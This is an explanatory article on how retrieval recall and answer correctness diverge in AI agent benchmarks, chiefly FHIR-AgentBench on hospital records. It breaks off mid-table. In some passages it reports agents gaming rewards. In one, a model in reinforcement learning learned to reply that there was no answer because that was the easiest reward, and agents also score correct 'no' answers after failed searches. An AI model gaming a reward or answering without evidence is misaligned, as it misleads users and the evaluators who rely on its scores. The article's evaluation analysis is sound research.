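# Correct answers without the right records: chance success on yes/no questions in agent benchmarks

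## What retrieval recall and answer correctness each measure

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools, such as a search function, and act on what they return. Many agents answer users' questions by searching a store of records, such as a hospital database, a document collection, a folder of personal files, or the agent's own notes from earlier conversations. A record is one unit the agent can retrieve, such as a database row, a page or a stored memory.

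Researchers test such an agent with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They can grade which records the agent retrieved and whether its final answer was right. The two grades often rise and fall together, but they don't have to. An agent can give the right answer without retrieving any of the records the question depends on, most easily when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no".

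### Grading the search

For each question, the benchmark's designers list the records needed to answer it, called the gold records. For *FHIR-AgentBench*, a benchmark of 2,931 questions about hospital patients, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) produced the list by rewriting the database query behind each question to return every row the answer depends on. For *Dhārā Bench*, a test of search over Indian classical texts and scholarship, Nagendra, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had experts pick the relevant passages by hand.

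Write G for the set of gold records and R for the set the agent retrieved. The overlap, R ∩ G, is the gold records that the agent found. Then, for one question:

- retrieval precision = |R ∩ G| ÷ |R|, the share of the retrieved records that are gold records
- retrieval recall = |R ∩ G| ÷ |G|, the share of the gold records that the agent retrieved
- answer correctness = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 if it does not

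Over a whole benchmark, answer correctness is the share of questions that earn a 1.

Suppose an agent is asked, "Did patient 204's potassium stay below 5.5 mmol/L throughout the March admission?" The chart holds four potassium results from that admission: 4.1, 4.8, 5.9 and 5.0. These are the gold records, and the reference answer is "no". The agent's search returns three of them (4.1, 4.8 and 5.0) and three sodium tests, so precision is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 and recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The search missed the 5.9 result, so the agent answers "yes" and correctness is 0.

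Suppose instead that the agent retrieves only the 5.9 result. Recall drops to 0.25, but a single high reading settles the question, so the agent's "no" is both correct and fully justified. Recall measures how much of the list the agent found, not whether it found enough to answer the question. For example, one question in Dhārā Bench asks what Nachiketa, a figure in the Kaṭha Upaniṣad, requested as his first boon and how Yama replied. The gold set has four passages, but one on the request and one on the reply are enough, so an agent can have complete support with a recall of 0.5.

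The list can also be incomplete. Nagendra and colleagues warn that they cannot claim to have found every relevant passage. A recall of zero therefore means that the agent retrieved nothing on the list, though it may still have retrieved something useful.

A system that retrieves everything always has a recall of 1 but very low precision, as the Stanford NLP Group points out in its textbook. The average patient in FHIR-AgentBench has about 9,000 records. If patient 204's chart were that size, an agent that retrieved all of it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 4 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.0004. Many benchmarks therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This agent's F1 would be about 0.0009.

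### Grading the answer

Agents usually reply in free text, so researchers often have a second language model judge whether the reply matches the reference answer. Lee and colleagues checked 500 such judgments by hand and agreed with 97% of them. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about the files on a personal computer, gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the agent's response, but no record of which files the agent opened. A separate calculation scores those files. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, also separates retrieval from the answer, because the judge that decides whether the needed fact reached the agent never receives the agent's answer.

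The definition of answer correctness therefore includes neither R nor G. Any retrieval result can occur with any answer result, as four runs on the potassium question show.

| What the agent does | Records retrieved | Gold records among them | Precision | Recall | Answer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all four results and reads them properly | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no | 1 |
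| Finds all four results but overlooks the 5.9 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | yes | 0 |
| Finds only medication orders, answers "yes" | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | yes | 0 |
| Finds only medication orders, answers "no" | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no | 1 |

The two runs that find only medication orders differ by one word, and that word is worth a full point of correctness.

Real agents produce these combinations too. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that had to count a patient's ostomy output measurements. The hospital stores those measurements as observations, but the agent searched the procedure records, so it retrieved the wrong records and answered 0 when the true count was 68. Another agent, asked how often a patient had been prescribed famotidine, retrieved the right records but looked for the drug's name in the wrong field and answered 0 when the correct answer was 1.

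Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when they have the right records. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that remember earlier conversations, gave 20 models exactly the gold memories for each question. The models scored between 78.7% and 96.3%, so even the best one missed almost 4% of the questions.

Tao and colleagues measured something close to the opposite combination, a correct answer without the right records. When the same models had to build and search their own memory, the share of correct answers with no support in the memories the model was working from ranged from 4.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 27.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. This is not quite the case in the table's last row, because a model can retrieve one of three gold memories and still give a correct answer that this memory does not support.

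In HippoCamp, an agent built on GPT-5.2 answered 48.2% of the factual questions correctly with a file-retrieval F1 of 24.6%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it was producing correct answers without retrieving the gold files. This may well be true of many questions, but the averages can't establish it, because F1 can be low when an agent opens too many files as well as when it misses the gold ones. For example, an agent that opens seven files, including the only gold file, has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.25. Telling these cases apart requires comparing recall and correctness question by question.

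### Averaging over questions

A benchmark report normally gives one recall figure for hundreds of questions. Macro-averaging computes recall for each question and takes the mean, while micro-averaging pools the records from all questions and computes recall once. Suppose an agent finds none of the 4 gold records for one question and all 96 for another. Its macro recall is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 50%, and its micro recall is 96 ÷ 100 = 96%.

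Lewis, in *Evaluating Text Categorization*, explains that search researchers have preferred the macro average because it gives each user's query equal weight, whereas queries with many relevant documents dominate a pooled figure. In Dhārā Bench, for example, one of the 325 questions accounts for 2,549 of the 7,578 gold links. That question would carry about a third of the weight in a pooled recall score, but it carries only 0.3% in the macro average, which the benchmark uses.

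The gap is often much smaller. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) asked research agents to find the papers that experts had cited in 72 surveys. The best agent's recall was 20.92% pooled and 22.14% averaged per survey, and the seven agents ranked in the same order either way. The main results put pooled recall next to per-survey precision, so a reader cannot assume that two columns of one table were calculated the same way.

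Pooling and averaging give the same number for answer correctness because each question has exactly one final answer. They also agree when recall for a group of questions is exactly zero, since the agent then found no gold record for any question in the group. But an average recall of 0.5 could come from finding half the records for every question, or from finding all of them for half the questions and none for the rest.

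### When the gold set or the retrieved set is empty

Some questions have no gold records because nothing in the store matches, and sometimes the agent retrieves nothing. In either case, a denominator can be zero.

| Gold records exist? | Agent retrieved anything? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0 ÷ 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |
| no | no | 0 ÷ 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |

Pooling mostly hides the problem, because a question without gold records adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of recall. Macro-averaging needs a value for every question, so it requires a rule for these cases. Lewis reports two earlier proposals by Tague, counting 0 ÷ 0 as 1 or discarding the query, and says Tague found neither entirely satisfactory. A software default can also settle the matter without users noticing. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support*,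 a widely used Python scoring function, sets undefined values to 0 by default and issues a warning.

The rule for scoring questions without gold records can change overall recall considerably. Suppose an agent averages 0.5 recall on eight questions with gold records and correctly retrieves nothing for two questions without them. Its overall recall is 0.5 if the researchers drop those two questions, 0.6 if they count each as 1, and 0.4 if they count each as 0. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, by Forman and Scholz, gives a real example from text classification. They split the test data into four batches, and in one batch the classifier labelled nothing as positive, which left precision undefined. The average F1 was 67% when they scored that batch as zero and 89% when they skipped it.

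Counting 0 ÷ 0 as 1 gives credit to an agent that correctly retrieves nothing when no records exist, but it gives the same credit to an agent that never searches. About 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have an empty answer and no gold records, so an agent that made no searches would have an average recall of about 0.24 under this rule.

Benchmarks handle these undefined cases differently. Lee and colleagues drop some and count others as 1. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) labels a case a "trivially empty pass" when the system was right to return nothing, and does not count it as evidence that retrieval works. DyadMem gives every question at least one gold memory, so recall is always defined and an empty retrieval is always a failure. Dhārā Bench does the same, and also fixes the denominator of precision at the number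 of places in the result list, so an empty list has a precision of 0.

When gold records exist but a search returns nothing, recall is zero rather than undefined, and dropping the question would inflate the agent's score. *FlyAOC* (2026), which tests agents on fruit-fly genetics literature, gives failed runs and empty outputs a recall of zero.

### Binary questions, base rates, empty questions and abstention

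A binary question has two possible answers, usually "yes" and "no". The base rate of an answer is the share of a benchmark's binary questions for which that answer is correct. If the correct answer to 140 of 200 binary questions is "yes", the base rate of "yes" is 70%.

An empty question has no matching records, so the right answer is "none", "zero" or "no". Some binary questions are also empty, which affects the base rate. One question in FHIR-AgentBench asks whether a patient was diagnosed with anything during the first hospital visit. The stored answer is "yes", and the gold records are the diagnoses. If there had been no diagnoses, the answer would have been "no" and the gold set would have been empty. For "was there any" questions like this one, the answer is "yes" exactly when gold records exist. The potassium question, by contrast, has four gold records whichever answer is true. The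 base rate among questions with gold records can therefore be far from the base rate of the whole benchmark. Only questions with gold records can have a recall of zero in the strict sense.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by reporting that the information was not found. Whether that is a failure depends on the question. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory assistant, distinguishes refusing to answer when the memory exists from inventing an answer when it does not, and treats them as errors with separate consequences. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) includes 20 questions, out of 100, about facts the conversations never mentioned, and reports separately how often the agent rightly declines to answer them. Every question in DyadMem is answerable, so Tao and colleagues give each abstention a zero. The 20 models they tested declined between 9% and 60% of the time.

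On yes/no questions, abstaining can be hard to distinguish from answering "no". Lee and colleagues record one agent's response to a yes/no question about an ultrasound-guided procedure as "Cannot determine / No". The true answer was "yes", so the response was wrong on either reading. If the true answer had been "no", the agent's score would have depended on whether the judge treated the response as a refusal or an answer.

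## Zero recall and non-zero correctness in FHIR-AgentBench

In Lee and colleagues' breakdown of their FHIR-AgentBench results, some agents have a retrieval recall of zero on a whole group of questions but still answer up to 10% of them correctly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to chance, especially on yes/no questions. The breakdown is detailed enough to check that explanation, and part of the effect appears to come from how the benchmark calculates recall.

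### How the benchmark works

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard format for exchanging health data. A patient's chart in FHIR consists of typed records that refer to one another. An Encounter record describes a hospital visit, an Observation holds a measurement or lab result, and a Condition holds a diagnosis. A prescription usually takes two records. The MedicationRequest holds the order and its date, and the Medication holds the name of the drug.

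The questions come from EHRSQL-2024, an earlier collection that pairs clinicians' questions with SQL database queries. The charts belong to 100 real, de-identified patients in the public demo version of MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. Lee and colleagues kept only questions about a single patient and removed those that FHIR data cannot answer. EHRSQL had put all text in lower case and moved every date to the same year, so they reversed both changes and reran the queries on the original database. They deliberately kept the questions whose queries returned nothing, the benchmark's empty questions, because benchmarks are commonly built on the assumption that an answer always exists.

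The gold records come from the same queries. Four fifths of the questions have zero to two gold records, while the rest average around 70, and the largest set has 2,257. Verily, the health-technology company that helped build the benchmark, reports in *Introducing FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) that all 2,931 questions come from 80 templates. Many questions therefore differ only in the patient, drug or date.

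Lee and colleagues tested five agent designs built from three tools. A query generator lets the agent write its own FHIR search. A retriever fetches every record of one type for a patient, or a single record by its ID. A code interpreter runs Python on whatever the agent has retrieved.

- Single-turn agents get one retrieval call and then have to answer. One version uses the query generator, one uses the retriever, and one uses the retriever with code.
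- Multi-turn agents can search repeatedly before answering. One version uses the retriever alone and the other adds code.

An average chart has about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the agents could hold only 32,000 at a time. The best design, multi-turn with code, answered 50% of the questions correctly using o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Lee and colleagues also ran three other models but split the scores by record type only for o4-mini.

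### The groups with zero recall

For the two single-turn agents that use the retriever, recall is zero on medication and location questions.

| Single-turn agent | Gold record type | Questions | Precision | Recall | Correctness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Medication | 498 | 0.1644 | 0.0000 | 0.0502 | 25 |
| Retriever + code | Medication | 498 | 0.1634 | 0.0000 | 0.1004 | 50 |
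| Retriever | Location | 7 | undefined | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Retriever + code | Location | 7 | undefined | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0 |

The paper does not report how many questions are in each group, but the counts can be inferred from the scores. Apart from 0 and 1, the only recall and correctness scores for location questions are 0.1429 and 0.8571, or one seventh and six sevenths, so there are probably 7 of these questions. Condition scores include 0.3714 and 0.9714, which are 13/35 and 34/35 and suggest 35 questions. The same method gives 44 questions about patient details, 108 about procedures, 392 about hospital visits, 498 about medications, 1,146 about observations and 701 empty questions. The counts add up to 2,931, the total number of questions, and reproduce the overall correctness of four of the five agents to four decimal places. For example, the single-turn retriever agent has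 638 correct answers across the groups, and 638 ÷ 2,931 = 0.2177, the published figure. The fit is looser for the multi-turn agent with code, so the calculations below exclude it unless otherwise stated.

Judging by its overall recall, the single-turn agent with the query generator has zero recall on medication questions too, and it answered 23 of the 498 correctly. Its recall is also zero on the 44 questions about patient details, and it answered none of them correctly.

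These correct answers have little effect on the overall scores. The retriever agent's 25 make up 4% of its correct answers and add 0.9 percentage points to its overall correctness. With code, the 50 correct answers add 1.7 points.

The reverse problem, finding the right records and still answering wrongly, is much more common. The multi-turn agent without code had an average recall of 0.61 on observation questions but answered only 8 of the 1,146 correctly. On patient details, its recall was 1.0 and it answered none of the 44 correctly. Lee and colleagues attribute much of this to irrelevant records filling the agent's context. Code helps because a program can filter thousands of records that the model could not read, but it can also introduce errors. One agent retrieved all of a patient's observations but counted three hemoglobin tests instead of two, because it matched the word "hemoglobin"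 instead of the code that identifies the test.

### Why a medication recall of zero may not mean that nothing was found

In the medication rows, precision is about 0.16 while recall is zero, which should be impossible under the paper's formulas. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of gold records the agent retrieved. If that number is above zero for any question, both scores for that question are above zero, and so are both averages.

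Rounding cannot explain the gap. An average over 498 questions rounds to 0.0000 only if the recall scores add up to less than 0.025. Finding one of two gold records on a single question would add 0.5.

A likely explanation is that the benchmark's code scored recall as 1 if the agent retrieved every gold record for the question and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the gold records for a question are one prescription and the drug record it points to. A single-turn agent fetches all 20 of the patient's prescriptions and then has no calls left to fetch the drug record. Its precision is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. Its recall is 0.5 under the paper's definition but 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. If every medication question needs both types of record, an agent limited to one type will have zero recall under the all-or-nothing rule on all of them.

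This is an inference from the published scores, but other evidence supports it. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same benchmark, states that the benchmark's medication questions require both record types. The multi-turn agents, which can make a second call, have a medication recall of 0.19 and 0.20 instead of zero. The recall scores also correspond to whole numbers of questions, as they would under an all-or-nothing rule. For the multi-turn agent without code, 0.1867 × 498 ≈ 93 and 0.6108 × 1,146 ≈ 700. This last evidence is weaker than it looks, because a tool that fetches every record of a type will usually find all the gold records or none, whatever the scoring rule.

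If this reading is right, the agents retrieved gold records for many of the medication questions. A mean precision of 0.16 means that the agent found at least one gold record in at least 16% of the cases where it retrieved anything. The scores of 5% and 10% would then measure how often an agent was right without the complete gold set, and the accuracy of agents that found no gold records would remain unknown.

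The location rows are easier to interpret. Lee and colleagues explain that precision is undefined when the agent retrieved nothing for any question in the group, so recall in these rows is zero under either definition. The agent probably retrieved nothing because of how the data is structured. In *FHIRPath-QA*, which covers the same 100 patients, Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) wrote a reference query that finds a patient's last care unit by starting from the hospital visit and following a link to the location. A single request for the patient's location records has no such link to follow. But with only 7 questions, we can infer very little from zero correct answers about how often an agent succeeds without evidence.

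### What could explain the correct medication answers

In their table caption, Lee and colleagues note that an agent that misses the records must still answer and may be correct by chance, especially on yes/no questions. They told the agents to say when they could not find the information, but an agent can ignore that instruction or treat a failed search as a "no".

The paper does not split the scores by answer type, so readers cannot test this explanation from the published results. If guesses on yes/no questions were right half the time, 25 correct guesses would require about 50 yes/no questions among the 498, and 50 correct guesses would require about 100. Either number is possible. However, the agents with and without code faced the same questions, and code does not make guesses more accurate. Chance could explain the increase from 25 to 50 only if the agent with code guessed more often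 where the other agent declined to answer or failed.

The agent may instead have worked out some answers from the prescriptions it did retrieve. For example, Frew and colleagues include a question about when a patient was last prescribed a medication intravenously. Their reference query needs only the route and date in the MedicationRequest records, not the drug's name. If the gold set for such a question also includes the drug record, an agent could answer correctly and still get an all-or-nothing recall of zero.

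This would also explain why code helps. Without code, the model has to read all the retrieved records, which often do not fit in its context window. Frew and colleagues built a retrieval agent on the single-turn design. With o4-mini, it failed on 36% of questions in clinicians' wording, mainly because the records exceeded the model's context limit. A program can search the same prescriptions without loading them into the model's context.

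Errors by the judge model are another possible source of non-zero correctness. Lee and colleagues had 500 of its decisions checked by hand. The reviewers agreed with 323 of the 331 answers it marked correct and 160 of the 169 it marked incorrect. The judge had therefore accepted 8 of the 168 answers (160 + 8) that the reviewers considered wrong, or 4.8%. Knorr and colleagues had a physician check a different judge model on 424 answers, and their figures imply a similar rate, with about 9 of 155 wrong answers accepted.

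If the judge accepted 4.8% of wrong answers in the medication group, an agent that got all 498 questions wrong would still receive credit for about 24, close to the 25 for which the retriever agent received credit.

But the judge's error rate cannot be that high for every kind of answer. The multi-turn agent without code got credit for only 8 of the 1,146 observation questions, and a 4.8% error rate would have given it credit for about 55 even if every answer had been wrong. Perhaps many of its responses were refusals or failed runs, which are easy to mark as wrong. The checked sample may also be unrepresentative, because the judge marked 66% of it correct, while no agent in the paper scored above 50% overall. Judge errors could account for much of the 5% score or very little of it, and they are unlikely to account for all of the 10% score.

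Lee and colleagues could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing the 25 and 50 answers with the records behind each one. This is more important because the 498 medication questions are probably variations on a small number of templates, so one template that an agent can answer from prescriptions alone might account for most of its correct answers.

### Perfect retrieval scores on empty questions

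Every agent has a precision and recall of 1.0000 on the 701 empty questions, but correctness ranges from 9% for the multi-turn agent without code to 74% for the multi-turn agent with code.

When a question has no gold records, the paper sets precision and recall to 1 if the agent retrieves nothing. If the agent retrieves something, precision is 0 and the question does not count towards recall. Recall on these questions is therefore 1 whenever it is counted.

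Precision could fall below 1, so a precision of 1.0000 would mean that none of the five agents retrieved any records for any of the 701 questions. That is hard to believe, because the retriever returns every record of the requested type, and a patient who never had a particular lab test will usually have had many others. More probably, the code set both scores to 1 whenever the gold set was empty, whatever the agent retrieved. This too is an inference, but it fits the overall figures. The single-turn retriever agent's recall scores add up to 995 on the 2,230 questions with gold records. Adding 1 for each empty question gives 1,696, and 1,696 ÷ 2,931 = 0.5786, which is the published recall.

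Without the empty questions, that agent's recall is 995 ÷ 2,230, or about 0.45. The same calculation gives these results for the other agents.

| Agent | Recall, all questions | Recall, questions with gold records | Correctness, all questions | Correctness, questions with gold records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, query generator | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Single-turn, retriever | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
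| Single-turn, retriever + code | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Multi-turn, retriever | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Questions with no gold records raise recall most for the agents that retrieve worst. They also change how the agents rank on correctness. The multi-turn agent without code is last of the four on the full benchmark but second on the questions with gold records. Including the questions without gold records raises precision as well. That agent's precision is 0.33 overall but only about 0.12 on the questions with gold records.

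An agent that never searched and always replied that there were no matching records would answer the empty questions correctly and score about 24%. Two of the five designs, the single-turn and multi-turn agents with only a retriever, scored lower.

An agent can report that a record does not exist because its search failed. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the first time a patient's respiratory rate fell below 23 on a particular day. It searched for a standard code that the hospital's data does not use, found nothing and reported that no such observation existed. The chart had a reading of 21 at 2 a.m., so the answer was wrong. If the chart had contained no reading below 23 that day, the same faulty search would have produced a correct answer with perfect precision and recall.

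*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) later showed this happening under controlled conditions. The researchers gave agents claims about synthetic patients and asked whether the chart supported them, refuted them, contained conflicting evidence or lacked enough evidence. Many tasks began with finding a completed hospital visit. FHIR marks these visits as "finished", so a search for "completed" fails. The researchers ran 3,600 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, once with ordinary wording and once with a note explaining the correct status.

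The note raised the share of fully successful runs, with the right labels, citations and searches, from 40.7% to 51.3%. But when "insufficient evidence" was the right label, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Both changes appeared again in a second experiment with new patients and two models. Cuturrufo and colleagues explain that a failed search can lead an agent to the right "insufficient evidence" label without examining the relevant records. Once the search works, the agent can misinterpret what it finds.

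### Later results on the same benchmark

The scores in Lee and colleagues' breakdown are from o4-mini in 2025, and later systems do considerably better. Knorr and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the benchmark with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Its correctness on 424 validation questions rose from 19.7% to 76.7%. Without such training, GLM-5 scored 58.7%, Gemini 3 Flash 51.9% and o4-mini 46.9%.

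The reward depended on the format and correctness of the final answer, not on whether the model retrieved the right records. Early in training, the model learned to reply that there was no answer, which Knorr and colleagues call the easiest reward to get. That reply was correct for 110 of the 424 questions, so always giving it would score about 26%, compared with 19.7% for the untrained model. The model later learned to answer questions that required working with the data, but lost some accuracy on those with no answer. It still did not reliably follow the link from a prescription to its drug record.

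*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) improved an agent by having a model write short instructions from the agent's past failures and keeping only those that helped on other questions. This raised the correctness of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 51.5% to 58.2% on 80 test questions. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues reported only answer correctness for this benchmark, as did Knorr and colleagues, so their results do not show how often the agents were right without the gold records.

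Verily reported 80% correctness and 90% recall for its own agent, which adjusts itself in response to its failures. If Verily counted recall as 1 on questions with no gold records, as the original results appear to, the agent's recall on the other questions was about 87%.

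## How an agent can be right without the records

Lee and colleagues attribute the correct answers at zero recall to chance, but guessing is only one way to be right at zero recall. An agent can also answer "no" by default, know the answer from its training, find it in a record that isn't on the gold list, or find a gold record that isn't counted in the recall measure. In the last two cases, the agent may have had good evidence.

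### Guessing

An agent asked whether patient 204's potassium stayed below 5.5 mmol/L may retrieve only medication orders, which contain no evidence either way. If it then picks "yes" or "no" at random, it will be right half the time, whichever answer is more common in the benchmark. A random answer to an open question, such as when the highest reading occurred, will almost always be wrong.

Some questions are open in form but still easy to guess. If a question asks how often a doctor prescribed a drug, and the true count is nearly always 0, 1 or 2, a guess will often be right. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) presents AI scanners that search transcripts of agents' runs for faults in the benchmark. One of these faults is "guessing vulnerability", and the paper's examples include small answer spaces and multiple-choice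 options that are easy to eliminate.

Language models do not guess "yes" and "no" equally often. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on nine tasks in English, German and Polish, and found that they leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". To know how a particular agent guesses, researchers therefore have to measure its bias.

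### Answering "no" after a failed search

An agent that searches in the wrong place usually gets back an empty list or a list with no matches, just as it would if it searched the right place for something that never happened. It then answers "no", "none" or "0", as one agent did in FHIR-AgentBench after looking for ostomy measurements among the procedure records. The answer is correct if the event never happened.

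An agent that habitually declines to answer can look cautious. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) used 51 questions to compare ways of searching a document, including five that the document does not answer. Two systems never invented an answer to those five, while another invented answers to four of them. But one of the two also declined to answer eight questions that the document does answer, so its success on the five is weak evidence that it had checked the document.

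The benchmark's definition of gold records determines whether a lucky "no" can appear at zero recall. If gold records are the rows that satisfy the condition, an existence question such as "Did patient 204 have a warfarin order in March?" has gold records only when the true answer is "yes". The potassium question has gold records whether the true answer is "yes" or "no".

Suppose an agent finds nothing relevant and answers "no" to both questions.

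| Question | True answer | Gold records | The agent's "no" | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the patient have a warfarin order? | yes | the warfarin orders | wrong | zero recall |
| Did the patient have a warfarin order? | no | none | correct | empty questions |
| Did potassium stay below 5.5? | yes | four results | wrong | zero recall |
| Did potassium stay below 5.5? | no | four results | correct | zero recall |

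When an agent finds none of the relevant records for an existence question of this kind (zero recall), the correct answer is always "yes". An agent that says "no" by default gets all of these questions wrong. Its lucky correct answers come from questions that have no relevant records.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the medication scores in FHIR-AgentBench, because all 498 medication questions have gold records. If the yes/no questions among them are mostly about whether a drug is in the patient's records, an agent that treated a failed search as a "no" would have got those questions wrong. To be right by chance, it would have had to answer "yes" without finding the drug. A "no" could still be right by chance on other yes/no questions, such as whether one dose was higher than another.

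### Knowing the answer already

Many benchmarks ask about public facts, which a model may have learned in training. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out which way the Earth orbits the Sun. Its search returned encyclopedia passages about the length and shape of the orbit, but none gave the direction. The agent correctly answered "counterclockwise" anyway.

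Researchers disagree about whether a correct answer given without the records is a fault. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train models to decline questions they have no basis for answering. They sort questions by whether the model can answer without documents and whether the retrieved documents contain the answer. If the model knows the answer but the documents don't help, they train it to answer from memory. If neither source has the answer, they train it to say "I don't know" and to avoid even the correct answer, because that could only be a lucky guess. Liu and colleagues are stricter about memory. They slightly reduce the credit for a correct answer when the agent found no support for it but the search engine could have supplied some.

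An answer from memory may be good enough for a user who wants a fact about the Earth's orbit. Answering from memory is a problem in a benchmark meant to measure search, and a more serious one in a hospital, where the answer should come from the patient's chart. A model normally can't have memorised a private chart, but the FHIR-AgentBench patients come from a public dataset, so some of their data could have been in a model's training text.

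An agent can use general knowledge to improve its odds even without the chart. Normal potassium is roughly 3.5 to 5 mmol/L, so "yes" is a sensible guess when the question is whether a patient's potassium stayed below 5.5. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. Asking when a patient last received insulin implies that they received it at least once, and asking whether the potassium returned to normal implies that it had been abnormal. Mohl and colleagues count prompts that unintentionally narrow the plausible answers as another guessing vulnerability.

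### Finding the answer in another record

A gold list often includes only one of several places where the answer appears. If a doctor wrote in patient 204's discharge summary that potassium peaked at 5.9, an agent could read the summary and correctly answer "no" without opening a lab result. Its recall would be zero if only the lab results were gold records.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) documents this with agents that run a computer simulation and then answer questions about its output. On 145 questions with numeric answers, an agent using GPT-5.4 got 59.3% right. For 97 of these questions, it read another file from the same simulation instead of the simulation's report. Of those 97 answers, 87 had more significant digits than the report gives, so they can't have come from it. The agent was about as accurate on the 97 questions as on the others.

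If a benchmark listed only the report as the gold record, this agent would have a recall of zero on two thirds of the questions but would still answer many of them correctly. Guessing could not explain that, because a model prompted for the number without the agent's tools scored only 1.4%, or 2.8% with step-by-step reasoning.

Some benchmarks label evidence at more than one level. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each question has an average of 2.9 gold documents, which contain enough to derive the answer, and 6.1 evidence documents, which include the gold ones and others on the same topic. An agent that works out the answer from the other evidence documents alone has zero recall on the gold list but not on the evidence list.

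### Having evidence that the recall measure misses

When researchers have no list of gold records, they sometimes check whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer. This works well for names and dates but fails on yes/no questions, because the agent infers the answer instead of copying it from a document. Suppose an agent is asked whether two film directors were born in the same country. It finds their birthplaces in their biographies and correctly concludes "yes". Neither biography needs to contain the word "yes", so the agent can fail the check even though it found the evidence.

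Liu and colleagues measured this failure in an audit of 169,615 questions used to train search agents. Yes/no questions made up 3.23% of these, and nearly all of them came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. HotpotQA also marks the documents that support each answer. Liu and colleagues ran the check on those documents, where it should always succeed.

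| HotpotQA questions | Number | Answer text not found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90,447 | 3,269 | 3.61% |
| Without yes/no questions | 84,966 | 34 | 0.04% |

Subtracting one row from the other leaves 5,481 yes/no questions, and the check failed on 3,235 of them, or 59%. The other 41% are probably not real successes, because the check ignores case and accepts a match inside a longer word, so the answer "no" matches "north", "known" and "another". On yes/no questions, the check can therefore fail when the agent has the evidence and pass when it doesn't.

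The damage was small in this case because few of the questions were yes/no. When Liu and colleagues removed those questions and retrained a model in a single short run, its accuracy on the two collections used for training rose by about 0.7 percentage points. The same check would be nearly useless in a benchmark made up mostly of yes/no questions.

The check also misses some supported answers to comparison questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 79% of the correct answers from Liu and colleagues' improved 3-billion-parameter agent appeared to have support in the search results, compared with at least 93% on each of six other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to support that the check missed, so some of the answers that appeared unsupported did have support.

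### How unsupported answers enter the total score

Answer correctness over a whole benchmark is a weighted average. Let r be the share of questions for which the needed records reached the agent, a the agent's accuracy on those questions, and g the guess rate, which is its accuracy on the rest. Then

A = r·a + (1 − r)·g

where A is overall correctness. In practice, a measured g includes every route described above, and not only guesses. The formula also requires a rule for deciding whether the records arrived, because an agent may have found some of them.

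Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, provide values for a and g on open questions. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and selected the 366 questions for which some agents had retrieved a gold document and others had not. Agents with a gold document answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for agents without one. Both figures cover the same questions, so the gap cannot be due to some questions being easier both to search for and to guess.

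*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports similar values for a small language model whose memory could hold only five facts. The needed fact reached the model for 47.3% of 300 queries, and the model answered 36.3% of all queries correctly. In 12.7% of all queries, the model had the fact but answered wrongly. It therefore answered 34.6% correctly with the fact, so a is about 73%. The remaining 1.7%, or about 5 queries, were correct without the fact, so g is about 3%. With no memory at all, the model scored zero. Other facts may have occasionally suggested a plausible answer.

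When g is this low, correctness is close to r·a, so a better search improves the score proportionally. This no longer holds when g is high. Liu and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after training with Search-R1, a method that rewards correct final answers but not retrieval. The counts below correspond to their published percentages for Bamboogle, which has 125 questions. "With evidence" means that the search results contained the answer text.

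| | Questions with evidence | Correct with evidence | Correct without evidence | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44 | 21 | 4 | 25 |
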